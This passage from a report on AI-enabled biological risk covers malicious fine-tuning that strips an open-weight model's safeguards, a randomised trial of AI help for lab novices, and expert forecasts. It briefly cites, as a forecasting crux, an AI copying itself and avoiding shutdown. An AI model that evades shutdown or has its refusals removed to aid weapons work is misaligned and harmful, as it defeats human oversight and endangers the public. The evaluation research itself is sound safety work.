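Testing can resolve some of the uncertainty without forecasts. Before publishing a model, a developer can remove its safeguards, train it to be as dangerous as possible and compare the result with existing models. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the team trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve security puzzles.

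The modified model still scored below OpenAI's closed o3. By these tests, anyone who could defeat o3's safeguards already had a more capable assistant, so the release mattered mainly for people who could not. The team also compared the modified model with other open models, which is needed to see what the release would add to the tools already available for download.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR (2025) judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. In one of those six, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology evaluations on which models had not exceeded the baseline, so whether a model was classified as high-risk could depend on that one result.

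Few developers seem to test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, proposed evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Forecasters estimating the risks of the other 36 families therefore lack evidence that developers could have collected, though the review does not show that those families are dangerous.

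Government tests have part of the same gap. CAISI switched off the external safeguards on closed models to measure their abilities, but it did not test any model after removing the refusals trained into the weights. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined attacker's version of GLM-5.2 might therefore trail the frontier by less than the published lag.

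Even a developer that tries to find the worst case can miss it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model could do after realistic tampering. An attacker may have better training data than the developer's test team, or use a method invented after the release.

Developers can also test whether a safer version would be worth publishing. Casper and colleagues describe research in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But another team's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer could apply the same malicious fine-tuning to the filtered and unfiltered versions and measure how much dangerous ability the filtering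 had prevented.

Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. This could produce real data on how often people try to misuse the model and how often they defeat its safeguards. But the people of most concern may avoid the model while the developer is watching and wait until they can download the weights.

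## Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. Many forecasts of epidemics assume that they do, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2028. Before the trial's results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to predict them and to say how different results would change their estimates of the danger.

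### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no biology teaching. Assessors checked samples against a fixed standard without knowing which group they came from.

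The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and all the materials were low-risk. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet plus AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
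|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session the gain there was significant (80% against 62.5%). That is weak evidence by itself, because with five independent tests and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed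 the step. The steps add some support, but less than 21 independent results would, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. This is above 1, although the raw ratio is below 1, because the model uses the many successes at easier tasks to make up for the few at harder ones. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison registered in advance.

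### What nine successes can rule out

There were only nine successes in total, so one or two lucky participants could swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which 150 people would have been enough to tell apart. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

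The difference in success rates is estimated more precisely than their ratio, with a confidence interval from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This range is hard to reconcile with the AI scenario in Righetti's risk model, in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus. The trial's tasks were also easier than making a virus, so mid-2025 models probably fell well short of that scenario. But expected harm depends on the ratio, and the trial's results don't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

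The results also show the error that comes from multiplying average success rates. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been independent, about two people in each group would have managed both. Five did in one group and four in the other, presumably because the same able people tended to succeed at each task. The numbers are small, but a risk model that assumed independence would have produced an estimate too low by a factor of two or three.

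The trial was easier than a real project in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, but harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Many got little out of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture.

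The AI group used models without their safety classifiers, which made them closer to open-weight models than to ordinary chatbots. But the comparison group had only the internet, so the trial measured uplift, not marginal risk.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts of the share of each trial group that would complete the three core tasks.

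| | Internet alone | Internet plus AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences and ratios compare one median with another, so they may not match what any single forecaster believed.

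The panel's forecast of 12% for the internet group was reasonable, since 5 successes in 76 mean the true rate is plausibly between about 3% and 14%. Its forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high, because 4 successes in 77 imply a true rate between about 2% and 13%. So the typical forecaster had a fair idea of what beginners can do without AI but greatly overestimated how much AI would help them. The trial's designers overestimated by even more, planning for 40.4% although they had consulted experts and run pilots.

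Superforecasters came closest on the success rates, and virologists did worst, perhaps because they find it hard to imagine how badly a beginner can do at a routine procedure. But the virologists' medians implied the smallest proportional gain from AI, a factor of 1.33, almost exactly the pooled analysis's estimate for the core tasks. That factor is more useful than the success rates for a risk model that multiplies an existing success rate by the effect of AI, so which group forecast best depends partly on how the forecast will be used.

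The gaps between the groups could also be due to chance. When the institute compared virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.179 for the internet group and 0.065 for the AI group. For superforecasters against all the experts, they were 0.727 and 0.239. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so the institute also resampled the answers. The groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples. The order is therefore probably real, but this was one trial, and a forecaster who was simply pessimistic about beginners would have scored well on it.

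The panel overestimated how much a model's answers would help a beginner in the laboratory. Experts in the 2025 survey had instead underestimated how well models would answer questions, expecting AI to take more than five years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test. If that pattern is general, it is a reason not to treat a surprising benchmark score as an equally surprising rise in danger.

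### How the result changed forecasts of an outbreak

The panel also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, after the institute had told them the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

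That is a small change for people who had expected five times as many successes in the AI group as there were. But there are good reasons for it. The question was about 2028, when people will have much better models than those in the trial. The definition also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which do not depend on beginners. In Righetti's model, people with biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the expected attacks at baseline.

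The trial's effect on the forecasts is harder to isolate because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, three months of other news had passed, and no comparison group made a second forecast without seeing the result. The range of answers narrowed considerably. The institute describes this as growing consensus, but some of the narrowing may be the usual drift towards a group's middle estimate.

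The institute also asked the panel for forecasts based on hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak forecast was 0.7%. In another hypothetical, the median was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in beginners' success went with roughly a fourfold rise in forecast risk.

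These three medians lie close to a straight line, and extending it to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that around two thirds of the 0.3% did not depend on whether beginners can do laboratory work. The inference is rough because a forecaster who imagines a 50% success rate is probably imagining AI that is better in other ways too. But it fits the small change after the real result, since a trial of beginners can only change the part of the estimate that depends on them.

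Few panellists expected to see a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. Even if the true rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result of a trial this size by about three percentage points. The forecasters seem to have taken the 2025 figure and added a little. They may have overcorrected, since AI quickly overtook earlier forecasters' predictions on the virology test.

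### The predicted rise that did not appear

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. OpenAI's o3 met that condition in April 2025, and METR (2026) describes the model as outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's panel made its first forecasts several months later. If the earlier experts had correctly predicted how such evidence would change opinion, the panel's baseline forecast should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3% again, even before the forecasters heard the trial's disappointing result.

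Random variation in who joined the panel cannot explain a gap this large. Three quarters of the new forecasters gave 1% or less. If half of the people the institute might have recruited believed 1.5% or more, fewer than one in 10,000 panels of 77 would have so many forecasters at 1% or less. But the institute may have recruited from a different population. Superforecasters made up nearly two fifths of the new panel, while the 1.5% was a median of experts only. That might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the 2025 survey.

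The definition of the outcome changed too. The earlier question required more than 100,000 deaths, while the new one also counted an outbreak that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. The same beliefs should therefore have produced a slightly higher forecast on the new question, which makes the gap more puzzling.

The two figures most likely differ because the forecasters were asked different questions. The 1.5% probably reflected both the match itself and the rapid general progress that such an early match seemed to imply. The new panel made its forecasts after a model had passed the test and no attack had followed. Some of the panel may have decided that the test measured less than people had thought. Others may not have known about o3's score, or may not have had it in mind, because a baseline question doesn't draw attention to a particular capability as a conditional question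 does.

People may also be poor at predicting how they will change their minds. Forecasters who say that a striking piece of news would multiply a risk by five may find it hard to abandon a familiar estimate when that news arrives among a hundred other items. The newer conditional forecasts could have the same problem, so the panel's median may not rise to 0.7% even if a repeat of the trial finds a fivefold uplift.

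None of this shows that 0.3% is more accurate than 1.5%. The later panel had more information, but it may have been slow to use it. The institute planned to survey the original respondents again, which would show whether the estimates differ because people changed their minds or because the panels had different members.

### What the result says about newer models

The trial used models from the middle of 2025, and some of its failures were due to the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Going by what people used in their last attempt at the cloning task, they found that only 29 in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, but many of those had requested wrong ones too. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded,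 which had made it look as though a lack of manual skill stopped the rest. As a share of the 29 with workable plans, the success rate is 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

Choosing the materials needs no manual skill, so a better model should help most with steps like this. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. This is an optimistic upper limit, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than those who did not. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

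So far, most evidence on newer models comes from computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and still relies on the mid-2025 trial for that evidence. It also cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial meant to help estimate the marginal risk of releasing the company's model, Beam. Beginners wrote a plan for a hazardous biological task with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and graders scored the plans. Fewer plans in the Beam group scored above zero, and the group's top score was lower. Beam therefore seems to add little for anyone who can already get Kimi K3. Comparing Beam with an available model is the right test for a release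 decision, but the sample was small and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

Anthropic has reached a firmer view of its latest models without a repeat of the trial. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though not a novel one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it put that model in the same category. These judgments draw on a range of tests, and a cautious company may assign a model to a category before the evidence is conclusive. Even so, they make it hard to treat the 2025 result as a description of AI today.

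The 2025 result therefore no longer supports the claim that the best available models, open or closed, give beginners little help in the laboratory. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to six months on general ability, so the best open models of late 2026 should be roughly comparable to closed models a year newer than those in the trial. No one has published an estimate of the lag in laboratory biology. The trial's figure for beginners without AI remains useful, because experts had disagreed about it and later trials can use it as a reference point.

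A repeat would have to be much larger to settle the matter. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% probability would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025. Giving participants more time would also help, if it raised the number who succeed. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, so money is not the main obstacle. Writing for METR, one of the trial's authors says the scarce resource is people who can run such studies, and proposes trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests run in between.

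The same author limits that proposal to releases a company can reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. A developer that publishes weights would need the trial's results before release. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year of work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

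## Why forecasters and expert groups disagree

Published forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%. Some of that spread comes from differences between groups, such as subject specialists and superforecasters, and some from differences between individuals in the same group. The rest exists only because surveys asked about different events. Better-worded questions can remove that last part, but they can't settle whether specialists or superforecasters are right.

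### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 partly to see whether superforecasters and experts could persuade each other. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. After the individual, same-group and mixed-group rounds described earlier, there was a last stage in which participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

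The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), Karger's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), and Bridget Williams's summary of the biological results, written with the institute. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
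| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by a pathogen, natural or engineered | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The gap between the specialists and the superforecasters was larger for AI than for pathogens in percentage points, but far larger for pathogens as a ratio. The specialists' figure is 84 times the superforecasters' for pathogens and eight times for AI. But the specialists' pathogen figure is the median of only seven people, because half of the 14 did not complete the final survey.

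The pathogen gap does not show that discussion failed, either. The organisers worried that written reasoning about how a pathogen could kill most of humanity might itself be dangerous, so they put those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons. Participants did discuss narrower questions about laboratory escapes and biological weapons, with thresholds such as 1,000 or 100,000 deaths, and the two groups gave fairly similar estimates on those.

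Williams suggests that some people's overall estimates did not match their estimates for particular routes, or that the specialists were considering routes the tournament left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The groups may also have agreed about how often an attack might kill 100,000 people but disagreed about whether one could kill nearly everybody. The agreement on smaller events is the more useful finding for a decision about open-weight models, because the 2025 survey and Righetti's risk model both concern epidemics of roughly that size.

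*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups argued about AI for months without materially changing each other's views, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The paper attributes this to people looking harder for confirming evidence when no outcome will soon show whether they were wrong. If that is right, sceptics presumably have the same bias.

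### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to understand what drove the disagreement about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The results also bear on a later objection to the XPT from the writer Scott Alexander and other readers, who said its discussions were too short and covered too many other questions for people who had barely encountered the arguments about AI.

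Eleven "concerned" participants, all subject experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated AI risk over eight weeks. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

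Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding. The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

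There is a mathematical reason to expect a small number. Let a be the concerned person's forecast of catastrophe, b the sceptic's, and p the chance that the near-term event happens. The subscript 1 marks their forecasts if it happens and 0 their forecasts if it doesn't. Each person's current forecast must equal the average of their own two conditional forecasts. If both give the event the same chance p, the expected gap afterwards is

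p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

provided the concerned person stays above the sceptic either way. On average, then, the answer closes none of the gap. A near-term question can be expected to bring two people together only if they disagree about what the answer will be, and experts and superforecasters in the XPT had often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

A crux that closes 5% of the gap on average can still change one person's forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative question with a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%. That forecast would fall to 6.2% if an event the participant considered 20% likely happened, and rise to 29.7% if it did not.

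The sceptics and the concerned group were closer on the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how quickly the danger would develop. This matters for open-weight models because a slower danger would leave more time to withhold later models.

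Such limited convergence is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. In the AI project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants could be deferring to friends, or they could reasonably expect respected colleagues to change their minds only in response to new evidence.

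### Disagreement within groups

Individuals disagree about AI-related biological risk much more than groups do. In the 2025 survey, biosecurity experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates. But in the panel that forecast the laboratory trial, the middle half of the estimates for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

LEAP found the same pattern on other subjects. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Individual experts still disagreed widely. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of them said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more. Half of the variance in LEAP's forecasts comes from this kind of disagreement, and the rest comes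 from individuals' own uncertainty.

That split doesn't carry over to forecasts of a catastrophe. When the question is whether something will happen, a person who gives it probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance through their own uncertainty, and for rare events this is much larger than the variance from disagreement between people. The five invented forecasts used earlier to compare aggregation rules ranged from 0.005% to 10%. LEAP's method would attribute only 7% of their variance to disagreement, although the highest is 2,000 times the lowest. For rare harms, the ratio between high and low answers is a better measure of disagreement.

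### Surveys that asked about different events

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey whose figures look far more alarming than LEAP's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The table compares their result for weapons and cyberattacks with the catastrophe forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in LEAP's ninth wave.

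| | LEAP, ninth wave | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | May to June 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Harm | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy |
| Period | By 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Lower estimate | 0.08%, if AI progress is slow | 12%, with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk |
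| Higher estimate | 1%, if AI progress is rapid | 21%, with no new measures specific to AI |
| Summary figure | Median | Mean |

The 12% estimate is at least 12 times any of LEAP's figures for 2030, but the different definitions could account for most of the gap. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The survey by Saeri and colleagues sets its threshold at one million deaths, and would also count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is more lenient than that of the XPT, which produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

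Another LEAP question shows how much the threshold matters when the panel stays the same. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, and the superforecasters' answers give about 18%. Both fall between the 12% and 21% from the other survey, though the match is partly luck, because LEAP's question has a much lower threshold for deaths and leaves out harm to democracy or privacy. But the LEAP panel gave at most 1% for the larger catastrophe and the equivalent of 16% for the smaller event, so a large gap between two surveys need not mean that their respondents disagree about the risks.

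Differences in method also widened the gap between the figures. A few high answers can raise a mean far above the median. Someone dividing 100 points among five levels may also be reluctant to give the worst level less than one point. Similarly, people in the earlier survey who were asked for percentages gave much higher chances of extinction. Even with pragmatic measures in place, the experts put all 24 risks above 5%, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups of users. Some of them may have been thinking of severe damage to rights or democracy, but a minimum that high across such different risks suggests that the format raised the answers.

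News coverage dropped most of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could kill millions of people, and its opening summary left out the financial threshold. The distinction between financial losses and deaths matters for policy because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A 12% chance of losing $100 billion would not justify the same restrictions as an equal chance of a million deaths.

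### Testing the explanations

Some forecasters start from how often an event has happened, while others reason through the steps that could lead to it. If this explains the disagreement, forecasters should agree where the historical record is long and diverge over unprecedented events. The XPT results fit that prediction fairly well, since the groups' forecasts were close for familiar kinds of biological event and far apart for extinction. In the follow-up, sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

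Forecasters can derive different base rates from the same history. XPT teams usually put the rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, but the rate depended on the period they chose. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to count attempts and suspected uses or only confirmed attacks. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a rate of zero for most of the questions, so those forecasts rested entirely on judgment. In the AI debate, both sides appealed to history but disagreed about which history was relevant. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed when humans reached new continents.

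In biology, different views on tacit laboratory skill, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, seem to explain only part of the range of forecasts. Someone who thinks this skill is the main barrier should expect AI to add little, and virologists did expect the smallest proportional gain from AI in the laboratory trial. But in the panel's forecasts about a repeat of the trial, a tenfold rise in beginners' success went with only about a fourfold rise in risk. A tenfold disagreement about beginners' abilities would therefore leave most of a 200-fold gap between two forecasters unexplained. Forecasters probably disagree more about how many people would attempt an attack and how far an outbreak would spread.

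Specialists may also be more worried than generalists because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to study it. If so, the gap should exist before any discussion begins and shrink when organisers recruit more broadly. The XPT's organisers advertised for experts in places such as the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people often discuss threats to humanity's survival. Their recruitment post there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers about their views on such risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute expects that its biological specialists were more concerned than people at an ordinary global health security conference would be.

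The gap between experts and superforecasters is smaller when the experts are recruited more broadly. The 2025 survey drew on molecular biology faculty as well as biosecurity workshops, and its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. LEAP recruited highly cited scientists, economists and industry staff, and its experts also mostly agreed with superforecasters. Recruitment is the best-supported explanation for the gap, though the surveys also asked different questions. This does not show that the worried specialists are wrong, because some of them may have become worried by studying the evidence. Superforecasters are also a selected group, who earned their status on short-term questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy.

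In the follow-up project, the institute went further and chose participants because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore shows how far apart two opposing groups can remain after long discussion, but it doesn't measure the difference between a typical specialist and a typical superforecaster.

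Secret information could also cause disagreement. Someone who has seen intelligence on foiled plots, or unpublished tests of a model, may have good reasons for a forecast that they cannot share. If this were a major cause, people with such access should differ consistently from other specialists, and discussion should reduce disagreement more on subjects where everyone can speak freely. The XPT gives little support to the second prediction, because participants could discuss AI openly and still did not converge. The first remains plausible for biological attacks, particularly for forecasts of the number of attempts. A survey could test it by asking respondents whether they had relevant restricted information, without asking what it was, and comparing the forecasts of those who had it with the forecasts of those who did not.

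### Widening the range or changing the weights

In theory, knowing that other sensible people disagree should change a forecaster's view. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people must agree if they start with the same beliefs and all know one another's current probabilities and rationality. Real forecasters start with different beliefs, so their disagreement can last. But a forecaster who gives 0.12% has some reason to be less sure if they know that capable people who understand the same arguments give 20%.

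Rich and Tracy found that in a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, accuracy fell as disagreement rose. Accuracy was more consistently related to disagreement than to the uncertainty that forecasters reported. These forecasters were predicting ordinary economic quantities and got regular feedback, so the result may not hold for epidemics. Still, it supports reporting a wider range when a panel disagrees, even if each member sounds confident.

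Giving one group's forecasts more weight requires evidence that its members have been more accurate on similar questions. Laboratory experience is a good reason to give virologists more say about which procedures beginners fail at, but not about how many terrorists will attempt them. When there is little evidence on accuracy, it is better to publish each group's figures separately. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a similar aim for the XPT, which was to make both groups' beliefs visible while accepting that both might be wrong.

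A decision-maker who needs one number can check how much it depends on the weight given to each group. With equal weights, the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration average about 10%. The average falls below 1% only if the concerned group gets less than 4.5% of the weight. To treat the risk as negligible, the decision-maker would therefore have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics' figure was right, not just prefer it. Several sceptics did not find their own low forecasts reassuring, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

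## The track record of forecasts about rare harms

When forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 or more, it would help to know who has been right in the past. Weather services have many thousands of scored predictions to check, but for biological attacks there are only a few old surveys. The XPT adds a first batch of scored questions, mostly about technology.

### Calibration and the Brier score

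A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose that 60 out of 200 possible events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 30% chance. Another gives 50 events a 90% chance and the other 150 a 10% chance, and 45 of the first group and 15 of the second happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

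The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both qualities. Its usual form for yes-or-no questions is

B = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

where n is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09. Because the formula squares the errors, confident mistakes are expensive. A forecast of 10% costs 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

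### Why rare events are hard to score

If one forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%, their Brier penalties in a year without an epidemic are 0.000009 and 0.000225. A forecaster who put the risk at zero would score best in such a year, with no penalty. In a year with an epidemic, the first two forecasters' penalties are 0.994 and 0.970. The first forecaster therefore does better than the second by about 0.0002 in each year without an epidemic but worse by 0.024 in a year with one, so one epidemic cancels a lead built up over about 110 years without one.

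A likelihood ratio gives a more direct comparison. It divides the probability of what happened under one forecast by its probability under the other. After n years without an epidemic, the ratio in favour of the first forecaster is

(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

which reaches 10 when n is about 190. Twenty quiet years give a ratio of only 1.27, enough to move someone who began undecided between the two forecasts to 56% confidence in the lower one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one. Even if 0.3% is exactly right, there is a better than 40% chance of at least one epidemic in 190 years, so the long wait might not settle the matter either.

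Asking more questions produces evidence faster than waiting. If the two forecasters differed in the same way about 19 unrelated kinds of disaster, ten years without any of these disasters would provide the same evidence. But the disasters would have to be independent, and the test would measure general skill at forecasting rare events rather than knowledge of biology. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past yields little information.

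### Forecasts of biological attack whose dates have passed

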